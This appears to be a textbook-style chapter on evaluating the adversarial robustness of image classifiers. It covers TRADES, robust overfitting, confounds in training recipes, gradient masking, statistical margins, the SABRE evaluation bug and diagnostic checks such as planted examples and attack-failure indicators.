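A model can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. Either it already misclassifies the original, or it classifies the original correctly but an attacker can push the image across a nearby decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the two shares natural error and boundary error, and robust error is their sum:

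$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

If a model gets 13 of 100 clean images wrong, and an attacker can change its answer on another 37, its robust error is 50%.

Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line divided into stripes of width ε whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that follows the stripes is always right on clean inputs, but its robust accuracy is zero because every input lies within ε of a boundary. If a classifier instead gives every input the same label, its clean and robust accuracy are both 50%, since no attacker can change its answer.

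TRADES therefore trains on a loss with one term for each part:

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The second term therefore penalises the network if an attack changes its output, whether or not that output was correct. A larger β puts more weight on this stability relative to the loss on the clean image. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The first term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so the total is 0.33 when β is 1 and 1.46 when β is 6.

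Zhang and colleagues' method won a 2018 competition with around 2,000 submissions. On CIFAR-10, they reported about 57% robust accuracy, against 47% for the best defence in the 2018 study of masked gradients. But the 47% came from a network that another group had trained earlier with different settings, so the ten-point gap includes any effect of those settings as well as the effect of the method.

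### Early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that researchers had been running plain adversarial training for too long. In ordinary deep learning, training for longer usually improves a network's performance on test images, or at least doesn't worsen it. Under adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, and then fell while the network kept improving on the attacked training images. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. The table shows accuracies under PGD, converted from their error rates, all for l-infinity limits.

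| Dataset and limit | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

TRADES also overfits. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code for a full training schedule, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. The original code avoids this by stopping one epoch after it cuts the learning rate.

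Rice and colleagues then gave plain adversarial training the same advantage by keeping the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) with the highest robust accuracy. The plain method reached 57.7%, against the 56.6% published for TRADES, with the same architecture and 20-step PGD attack that Zhang and colleagues had used. Under a slightly stronger version of the attack, the plain method reached 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of almost all the newer training algorithms.

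They picked the plain network's checkpoint by its score on the test images, which favours a checkpoint that happens to do well on those images. To see how much this mattered, they held back 1,000 training images from a smaller network and used them to choose its checkpoint. The checkpoint chosen this way scored 53.1% on the test set, while the checkpoint with the highest test score reached 53.3%. The bias is therefore small here, and a researcher can avoid it with almost no downside.

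Several standard remedies for overfitting, such as stronger penalties on large weights or blending pairs of training images, did no better than early stopping when training ran to the end. Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images was clearly better than early stopping alone. Overfitting may be avoidable in principle. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that some networks can fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, if the classes are well separated and the perturbations are not too large. They constructed such networks but did not show that ordinary training would find them.

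### Weight decay and the lead that came back

The comparison by Rice and colleagues also had a hidden difference in weight decay, a setting that pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at each update. Zhang and colleagues had used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues had used 0.0005. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings of 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. The methods used three different values of weight decay, between 30 and 300 training epochs, and batch sizes (the number of images per update) from 32 to 256. Only two stopped training early.

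Few readers would notice a difference in weight decay between two training recipes, but it can have a large effect on robustness. Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10, a network 34 layers deep and ten times the standard width, with plain adversarial training. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 52.2%, while clean accuracy hardly changed (85.9% and 86.1%). A researcher who tuned weight decay on clean accuracy would have had no reason to choose the more robust setting.

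They also retrained TRADES with both values on the same architecture. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255.

| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

TRADES is ahead in both columns, by 2.2 points in the first and 1.6 in the second. But the plain method is ahead by 1.3 points when it uses the larger weight decay and TRADES uses the smaller one, as in the comparison by Rice and colleagues. The two groups also differed in how they ran certain normalisation layers while generating the training attacks. With the original TRADES setting for those layers and the smaller weight decay, TRADES reaches 51.5%, still below the plain method's 52.2% with the larger weight decay. So the difference in weight decay partly explains the conclusion that early stopping had erased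 the advantage of TRADES.

Most of the other settings mattered less. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less confident answers, raised the score by up to about a point. Gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of training made almost no difference. Replacing the usual optimiser with Adam, another popular one, lowered the score by more than four points on a smaller network, though Pang and colleagues tried Adam with only one learning-rate schedule.

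The attack used for evaluation can also hide the effect of a training setting. To save computation, one published method ends the training attack early on images that already fool the network. In one version, this raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to 86.6% and lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD by only 0.4 points, but it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points.

### Architecture, data and activation

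In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 networks to measure such factors separately. They started with plain adversarial training of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and changed one thing at a time, both with CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 additional web images labelled by an ordinary classifier. They used held-out images to choose checkpoints and tested the final networks with a combination of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack.

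The plain method scored 50.80% without the additional images and 58.41% with them. The table shows how many points each change added or removed.

| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With additional images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES loss | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| MART, a later variant of the loss | +1.13 | −0.16 |
| Averaging the weights over the course of training | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| Swish activation function instead of the usual ReLU | +0.80 | +1.13 |
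| Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps | −3.31 | −0.54 |

An activation function is the operation that each unit applies to its input, and Swish is a smooth alternative to the function that replaces negative values with zero. Other smooth functions did not help consistently. The additional images added 7.6 points, and a larger network, WideResNet-34-20, added about 2.1 without the extra images. Both had a larger effect than any change of loss in the table.

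Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES, weight averaging, Swish and a much larger network. With additional images, this combination reached 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, 6.35 points above the previous best. With a network the same size as the previous best, the gain was 3.27 points, so almost half of the improvement came from the larger network. A reader who saw only the 6.35-point gain could easily have credited all of it to the training method.

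In these experiments, TRADES was more robust than plain adversarial training but less accurate on clean images. Without additional images, its robust accuracy was about one point higher and its clean accuracy about two points lower (82.7% against 84.9%). The plain method can make a similar trade if the trainer increases the perturbation limit during training. With a training limit of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255, its clean accuracy was 83.6% and its robust accuracy at the usual limit was 51.8%, which nearly eliminated the lead of TRADES, whose robust accuracy was 51.9%. With additional images, TRADES kept a lead of 0.7 points in robust accuracy over the same adjustment, but its clean accuracy was a point lower.

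A single robust accuracy figure is therefore not enough to tell which method is better. A fairer comparison is to train each method at several points along its trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, varying β for TRADES and the training limit for the plain method, and then compare robust accuracy where clean accuracy is about equal.

### Settings of TRADES that mask gradients

Researchers often use TRADES as a baseline, so its figures need to be reliable. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that under some settings it produces networks with masked gradients, and that whether this happens can depend on chance. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the images. The table shows one normal and one unstable run.

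| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network is only about half as robust as the normal one under AutoAttack, although it looks better in every respect under PGD. Square Attack does far more damage than PGD even though it uses no gradients, and this is one of the five warning signs from the 2018 study.

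Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square. They trained ten networks for each combination of settings. With a learning rate of 0.1, the numbers of unstable runs were as follows.

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate helped in some cases. At a batch size of 128 and a β of 3, cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the count from ten to zero.

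The likely cause is the second term of the loss, which compares the network's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean one. As with training on one-step attacks, the network can reduce this term without becoming robust by making the training attack find only harmless changes. In an unstable run, the gap between training accuracy on clean and attacked images suddenly shrank. In some epochs the network did better on the attacked images, which should be impossible if the attack is working.

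To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues used a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It estimates how much further the attack could have raised the loss if it had followed the gradient at the point where it stopped:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}=\epsilon\,\|g\|_1-\langle x'-x,\;g\rangle$$

Here x′ is the attacked image, g is the gradient of the loss there, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose there are two pixels, a limit of 0.03 and a gradient of (2, −1). The largest possible value of the second part is 0.03 × 3 = 0.09. If the attack has changed the pixels by (0.03, −0.03), the second part reaches this maximum and FOSC is zero. If it has changed them by (−0.03, −0.03), the second part is −0.03 and FOSC is 0.12. A high value means that the gradient at the end of the attack doesn't match the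 path the attack took, as happens on a jagged loss surface.

Some unstable runs recovered on their own after what looked like an unusually difficult batch. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the images in ten batches whenever FOSC rose above a threshold, and they saved no checkpoints from those epochs. On the seeds that had been unstable, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, which is about the same as in normal runs.

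They concluded that nobody should fully trust unmodified TRADES as a baseline. That is a little too strong for the usual way of training, because most of their runs kept the learning rate constant, whereas most published recipes lower it. When they lowered it, all three runs with a β of 1 were unstable, with 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack, but the three runs with a β of 3 and the three with a β of 6 were all stable. Three stable runs are weak evidence that a setting is safe, though, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. On CIFAR-10, only one of 18 runs was unstable. The comparisons by Pang and colleagues and by Gowal and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and strong attacks, so this kind of masking probably did not distort them.

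Other variants have the same weakness. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network with MART, and its accuracy was 71.1% under 20-step PGD but 60.6% under their stronger attacks.

### Holding the recipe fixed

To credit a gain to a new method, researchers have to compare the method with a baseline that uses the same architecture, training data, computing budget, tuning effort, rule for choosing the checkpoint and final attack. Matching the data takes more care than matching the architecture, because two sets of additional images can differ even when they are the same size. For example, Gowal and colleagues collected a new set of 500,000 images by the same procedure as an earlier team but used a different classifier to select and label them, and robust accuracy rose by 0.7 points.

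Training two methods for the same number of epochs is not always a fair comparison. With CIFAR-10 alone, plain adversarial training did best at 200 epochs, with 50.8%, against 49.9% at 100 and 50.2% at 400. With additional images it did best at 400. If a new method learns more slowly than the baseline, a schedule chosen for one will handicap the other. The methods may also need different amounts of computation per epoch. If the new one takes twice as long, the baseline should get the same total computation, through a longer schedule, more attack steps or a larger network. Work on scaling laws has since studied this choice in more detail. The shape of the network matters as well as its size. Of two networks that each took about five hours to train, the deeper, narrower one scored a full point higher.

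It is fairer to give each method the same number of trial runs over equally sensible ranges of settings than to give every method identical settings. Pang and colleagues found that several activation functions did much worse with a weight decay of 0.0005 than with 0.00005, although 0.0005 was the best choice for the standard network. A researcher who used 0.0005 throughout would have blamed the activation functions for the effect of a bad setting. Researchers rarely tune methods equally, because they have usually spent months on their own method and copied the baseline's settings from an old paper. Unequal tuning has also affected comparisons of defences with provable guarantees.

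Trying more settings tends to raise the best score even when the settings make no difference. Suppose that repeated trainings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, as Gowal and colleagues measured for their baseline. The best of 30 trials will then be about half a point above the average. If the new method gets 30 trials and the baseline gets only one, chance alone gives the new method an advantage of about half a point. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds and reporting those results removes this advantage.

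The rule for choosing a checkpoint should use held-out images and an attack strong enough to expose masking. Li and colleagues initially chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD, which is a common rule. But masking raises this accuracy, so the rule tends to favour masked checkpoints. Running Square Attack on a few hundred held-out images at each candidate checkpoint would catch the worst cases with little compute.

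### How large a lead has to be

A test set is a sample, so a measured accuracy would have come out slightly differently with other images of the same kind. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% robust accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is plus or minus 3.1 percentage points on 1,000 images and 1.0 point on 10,000. Researchers often run slow attacks on 1,000 images, which is too few to measure most of the gains in this section if each network is scored on a different sample.

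When two networks are tested on the same images, a paired comparison is much more precise. Suppose networks A and B are attacked on the same 10,000 images, with these results.

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 4,660 | 420 |
| A wrong | 340 | 4,580 |

A has 50.8% robust accuracy and B has 50.0%. The images on which both succeed or both fail tell us nothing about which is better, so only the 420 and the 340 count. The lead is (420 − 340)/10,000, or 0.8 points. Writing b and c for these two counts, its 95% margin is

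$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which comes to about 0.5 points. The lead is therefore probably between 0.3 and 1.3 points. If we ignored the pairing and treated the two accuracies as independent, the margin would be about 1.4 points, and the same lead would look like chance. The calculation needs the result for each image, which readers cannot recover from two published averages, so authors should release these results or report the two counts.

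This test shows that network A would probably beat network B on more images of the same kind, but not that A's method would win again if someone retrained both. Each training run uses different random starting weights and a different image order, so it produces a different network. Gowal and colleagues trained their baseline ten times and reported 50.80 ± 0.23%. If 0.23 is the standard deviation, the difference between two single runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 0.33 and a 95% margin of about 0.6 points. Combining this with the uncertainty from the images gives a margin of about 0.8 points, the size of A's lead. The true margin is slightly smaller because this counts a little of the variation twice. Averaging five runs of each method would reduce the part due to training randomness from about 0.6 points to 0.3.

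By this standard, TRADES's 1.1-point lead over the plain method is probably real. Gowal and colleagues compared the better of two TRADES runs with the average of ten baseline runs, but choosing the better of two adds only about 0.1 points. Some of their smaller findings are less certain. For example, they describe increasing the additional images from 500,000 to a million as harmful because accuracy fell by 0.23 points, but that drop is well within the variation between seeds.

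Seeds can matter far more than this when training is unstable. At a β of 3 and a batch size of 256, seven of ten TRADES runs on CIFAR-100 were masked, so a researcher who trained only one network could have got either result. An average and standard deviation would describe such results poorly, so it is better to report every run.

None of these margins accounts for the error a weak attack introduces. The unstable network in the table above was 4.3 points ahead of the normal one under PGD, a lead that would pass any of these tests on 10,000 images, but it was almost ten points behind under AutoAttack.

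### The undefended baseline

Comparing robust models only with each other doesn't show how much clean accuracy they all lose relative to undefended models. In VanillaBench, Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of undefended models from that of each of the 186 models on RobustBench's four adversarial tracks. One reference is the best undefended model on record for each dataset, with 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet. The other is an undefended model with the same or a similar architecture. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points.

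| Track | Mean clean accuracy of robust models | Gap to best undefended model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

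The gap in clean accuracy between a robust model and the best model matters to someone choosing a classifier for a product, who could pick any architecture. It overstates how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself, because many of the robust models use older or smaller designs. The gap to the matched reference is closer to that loss. Only two robust models had higher clean accuracy than their matched reference, each by about 0.4 points.

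The matching is rough, however. Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 models and used a related architecture as a proxy for another 94, leaving two with no match. For example, WideResNet-70-16 is compared with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. An undefended WideResNet-70-16 might well score higher, which would make the true gap larger. On CIFAR-100, 28 of the 38 matches are proxies. Excluding them shrinks the average gap by 3.5 points, although this may be partly because the ten remaining models differ from those excluded.

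Comparing a robust model with an undefended one of exactly the same architecture doesn't control for differences in training. The undefended accuracies come from original papers and public code collections, each with its own training recipe, and about a quarter of the robust models on the main CIFAR-10 track used additional data. A wrong accuracy for a single undefended model can also distort the results. In an earlier version, one robust model seemed to beat its undefended counterpart by 21 points, until Bunzel corrected the figure for the undefended ResNet-18.

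Researchers who propose a new method can avoid these problems by training an undefended copy of their own network with the same data and schedule. If the adversarial training uses ten PGD steps per image, training the copy adds less than a tenth to the compute needed for a single robust model.

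## SABRE: a bug in the test and the checks that reveal one

A bug in the attack code can make a comparison worthless even when architecture, data and tuning are matched. Most such bugs weaken the attack, which raises the defence's score, and researchers have little reason to look for a mistake in a result they hoped for.

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defence that filters each image by frequency and rebuilds it before classifying it. ME-Net had cleaned up images in a similar way. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had published DEEPSEC five years earlier, accepted the paper. *Sabre* claimed to cut the success rate of attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. That would be remarkable at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, where attacks can fool even the top model on RobustBench on about 21% of the images it classifies correctly when not attacked.

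Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, changed one line of the evaluation code, and SABRE's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

### A wrapper that hid the gradient

That line put SABRE's filter inside a BPDA wrapper, which helps when a step has no useful gradient. SABRE's filter did have one, and the wrapper replaced it with a poor substitute. Once Carlini removed the wrapper, the attack could follow the filter's real gradient.

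For example, suppose a filter in front of the linear model with weights (2, −1, 3) replaces each of the three inputs with their average, m. The score is then 2m − m + 3m = 4m, so the best attack lowers all three inputs by the full limit ε, which lowers the score by 4ε. An attacker who treats the filter as if it did nothing uses the gradient (2, −1, 3), which lowers the first and third inputs but raises the second. The average then falls by only ε/3 and the score by 4ε/3, a third of what is possible. More steps don't help, because the substitute gradient is the same at every step.

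### The authors' replies and the later versions

Carlini reported the bug to Diallo and Patras before publishing. They answered that their first code release was incomplete and released a new version. The main sources for their replies are Carlini's paper and his blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024).

The new version rounded the pixel values, a step that the paper had not mentioned. A formula in the code set the number of decimal places according to the perturbation limit. It gave one decimal place at a limit of 8/255 and none at the MNIST limit of 0.3, so every MNIST pixel became black or white. Rounding does need BPDA, but this time the evaluation code left the wrapper out. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the defence a second time.

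Diallo and Patras then said that the fix needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini asked them for it six times over six weeks, and also asked the conference's chairs for help, before publishing the first version of the attack paper on 6 May 2024. Later that month Diallo and Patras supplied code with about 300 lines of changes. Carlini broke that version by disabling a single line. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), AI agents cut the accuracy of the first version of SABRE from 99.8% to 3.1% but made almost no progress against a later version.

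The authors said they left the extra components out of the paper because these details were not fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini disagreed, replying that if the defence fails without the new component, the paper should have described it. The explanation that the first release was incomplete is plausible, since people often break research code while tidying it for publication. But if the published figures came from code that included the rounding, the paper did not describe the defence that its authors tested.

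The case also supports Carlini and colleagues' advice to release the full source code and the trained model, since nobody could have found the misplaced wrapper by reading the paper. They recommend releasing the model that produced the published figures, because results on a different one may not be comparable. They also recommend adding a simple script that runs the whole defence on one input. Checking a defence takes far longer without code. In their study of masked gradients, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. SABRE's history suggests that authors should also archive the exact version behind each published table and treat any later change as a new defence with its own results.

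### Warning signs in the published figures

The cause was in the code, but the paper's own results already showed that something was wrong.

In one row of results, the defence had 83% accuracy on clean images and 94% under attack. An attacker can always submit the original image, so true robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Diallo and Patras replied that the filter had removed noise from the inputs and so made them easier to classify. That might explain why the model did better on those images, but it doesn't make the test valid, because, as Carlini pointed out, an attack that returned every image unchanged would have been stronger than the attacks in the paper.

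A 100-step attack also did worse than a one-step attack. A well-tuned 100-step attack should do at least as well, although a single large step can occasionally succeed where a poorly tuned series of small steps gets stuck.

The SABRE paper's graph for MNIST showed high accuracy at an l-infinity limit of 0.5. Carlini's paper gives the accuracy as about 92.66%, which GPT-4 estimated from the graph, and the blog post says only that it was over 60%. Either figure is impossible, for the same reason as the Error Correcting Codes result at that limit. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the attacker can turn every test image into the same grey square, and the model can give that square only one label. The most common digit in the MNIST test set is 1, with 1,135 of the 10,000 images, so the highest possible accuracy is 11.35% for any model and any defence.

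A similar argument works at smaller limits. If two images with different labels differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, an attacker with a limit of ε can turn either one into the image halfway between them. The model can give that halfway image only one label, so it cannot be robust on both originals. At a limit of 0.5, this applies to every pair of images with different labels. At a limit of 1, an attacker can replace any image with any other, so any model that gives more than one answer has a robust accuracy of zero. Yet in 2023 the same conference had published a defence with a reported attack success rate of only about 30% at a limit of 2.5.

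SABRE's paper also reported a robust accuracy for its adversarial training baseline far below what other groups had measured. The baseline was probably badly trained or set up. Weak attacks can't explain the low figure, because they would have raised it. A reader could have noticed the problem by comparing the figure with a public leaderboard.

### What the 2019 checks can detect

Carlini and colleagues had recommended checks for most of these signs five years earlier. They included each check because it would have exposed the flaw in several failed evaluations they knew of. The table lists the checks most directly relevant to bugs in an attack.

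| Check | What a bad result suggests | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a one-step attack with an iterative one | Poor step size, a bug or masked gradients | Two attacks that fail equally, for example because the gradient is zero |
| Raise the limit until accuracy falls to chance | An attack that is stuck or wrongly applied | An attack that succeeds only with much larger changes than necessary |
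| Double the number of iterations | An attack that stopped too early | An attack that never moves, which also appears to have finished |
| Compare with gradient-free and transfer attacks on each image | Masked gradients | A defence that obstructs all of them |
| Try many random changes | A gradient attack that misses easy cases | Rare adversarial examples |
| Remove the defence and attack what remains | Attack code that doesn't work on anything | A bug in how the attack handles the part removed |
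| Run a new attack on a defence known to be broken | A new attack that is always weak | A problem specific to the defence under test |

The first two checks revealed the bug in SABRE's evaluation, but some of the others probably would not have. For example, removing the filter would also have removed the wrapper, and the attack would have worked normally on the ordinary network that remained.

How long an attack runs also matters. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, whereas gradient-free attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. In one case, a white-box attack needed a million iterations. For random search, they suggest trying a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images. The search should start with large changes and look for smaller ones after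 each success. If a defence makes random choices, the tester should first fix those choices and confirm that the attack succeeds, then gradually bring the randomness back.

They call the checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every check, and even the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not pass them all. A failed check is therefore a reason to distrust the test, but showing that the defence is weak still requires a better attack.

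The checks are designed to detect attacks that are too weak, but a bug can also make an attack too strong. The code for one attack published in 2024 let pixels change by up to 160/255, twenty times the intended limit of 8/255. When others enforced the limit, the targeted defence kept some of its robustness. Measuring the distance between each final image and its original catches this mistake and takes very little computation.

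### Planting adversarial examples

The planted-example test of Zimmermann and colleagues gives more direct evidence about an attack, because the evaluator already knows the right answer. They compare a defence paper to a mathematical proof, which a reader can reject by pointing to a faulty line, without proving the opposite. A reader should be able to reject an evaluation in the same way.

For most of the 13 defences, they trained the network's new last layer on 999 random images inside the limit and one planted image at a corner of the permitted region, where every pixel has changed by the full amount. They did this for each of 512 CIFAR-10 images. They also rescaled the new layer so that its scores covered the same range as the old layer's, because very large or small scores can themselves make an attack fail.

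The layers before the last one don't change, so any rounding, filtering or misplaced wrapper stays in place. SABRE's first evaluation might well have failed this test, because its attack would still have followed the wrong gradient.

The evaluator has to choose how hard to make the test. Even a poor attack will pass if many images near the original count as adversarial, and a good attack may fail if hardly any do. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. For comparison, the evaluator gives random search about as many tries as the attack.

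One defence from 2019 shows that making the planted test harder helps separate good attacks from bad ones. The original PGD attack left the defence with 32.32% accuracy, Auto-PGD left it with 8.16%, and FAB left it with 0.71%. As the team made the test harder, PGD and Auto-PGD scored lower, while FAB still found an adversarial example every time.

Defences that detect and reject adversarial examples need two versions of the test. In the first, the detector accepts the planted image. But a detector built for the original task may reject almost nothing in the test's new task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The second version therefore reverses the detector's decisions, so that the attack has to find an image the detector would normally reject. The original attack on a detector called ML-LOO found planted examples only 26% of the time in one version and 63% in the other.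 The team's replacement attack, which also imitated the internal values of an ordinary image, found them 99% of the time and lowered the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One was EMPIR's, which attacked the wrong label. In the other case the test was too easy, and random search succeeded more than 75% of the time however the team adjusted the test. In four cases, a later attack had broken the defence but still failed the test. Such an attack is still valid, because an adversarial example within the limit counts however the attacker found it, but the failure suggests that an even better attack may exist.

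The method also needs a last layer that the evaluator can retrain, so it may be impossible to adapt to some classifiers, such as one that compares generative models of each class.

### Indicators of attack failure

A failed planted test shows that an attack is too weak but does not identify the fault. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposed six automatic measurements, each linked to a particular fault and a remedy.

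| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over many draws |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that is not one | Return the best image found |
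| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss is still improving when the attack stops | Use more steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the substitute model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the attack's loss |

To measure instability, the evaluator draws 100 images very close to the original and compares their losses with the original loss, L₀:

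$$V(x)=\min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\;1\right)$$

The two defences with unstable losses scored 0.41 and 1.00, while every other model scored below 0.04, so the exact threshold matters little.

To detect incomplete optimisation in an attack that minimises its loss, the evaluator tracks the lowest loss so far and calculates how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. Suppose the lowest loss starts at 5.0, reaches 1.2 after 90 steps and ends at 1.0 after 100. The last ten steps contributed 0.2 of a total improvement of 4.0, or 5%. This is above the 1% threshold, so the attack should run for longer.

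The order of the checks saves computation. The evaluator first looks for missing or unstable gradients on ten images, because a full attack is pointless until those problems are fixed. After the attack, the evaluator checks the indicators for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If none of them triggers and the attack still fails, the evaluator reruns it with no limit on the perturbation size.

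Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defences, most of which other researchers had already broken. They used 100 test images for each.

| Defence | Main faults in the original attack | Original accuracy | After the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (MNIST) | Unavailable gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 67% | 9% |
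| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Incomplete optimisation | 48% | 0% |
| Weakness into a Strength, one detector only | Incomplete optimisation | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression, with a layer that distorts gradients | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Incomplete optimisation | 75% | 3% |

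No indicator triggered on two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. This is a useful control, but two models are too few to estimate how often false alarms occur.

Silent success is the simplest fault in the list, and it was common. The versions of PGD in four popular libraries (CleverHans, Foolbox, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image they tried. This discarded a successful adversarial example for 23% of the test images on k-Winners-Take-All and 33% on random input transformations. Many published defences may therefore have looked more robust than they were merely because their tests used a standard library.

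The indicators can't replace an attack designed for the defence, because someone still has to work out a better loss or substitute model when the last two trigger. An evaluation that triggers none of them may also be wrong, because they cover only known faults. Even after the remedies, k-Winners-Take-All kept 9% accuracy, while the attack by Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to zero. Two indicators still triggered on some images, which correctly suggested that a stronger attack was possible.

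The unconstrained test is especially prone to false alarms. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of Auto-PGD on six other published defences, five of them from RobustBench. With no limit on how much they could change an image, the attacks failed on two to five of the ten images tried for each RobustBench model, and on all ten for the sixth defence. The team concluded that all six robustness figures were unreliable, which now looks too strong for the five RobustBench models. Those models mostly differ from ordinary networks in how they were trained, and the leaderboard's known large errors are all on models with an added component. An attack with no limit can get stuck far from the original image, in a region that an attack limited to 8/255 never reaches.

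## Diffusion purification: testing a defence that uses randomness

Many of the failed evaluations described so far were caused by one wrong setting or line of code. Diffusion purification is hard to test even when the code is right. Computing its gradients takes a lot of memory, and the defended model can give different answers for the same image on different runs, so testers have to decide which run to count.

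### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a generative model that turns random noise into a realistic image by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean up images before classification. Their defence, DiffPure, first mixes the attacked image with random noise:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\;x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta$$

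Here xₐ is the attacked image, η is noise that the defender draws afresh each time, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the setting t* increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, most of which add a little new noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

On CIFAR-10, t* was 0.1, which makes α about 0.90. On a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while an attacker with a limit of 8/255 can change a pixel by up to about 0.06. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's change but leave the object recognisable. The attacker's change survives if t* is too small. If t* is too large, purification may change what the image shows, for example from a cat to a dog. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a newer variant, calls this purification error.

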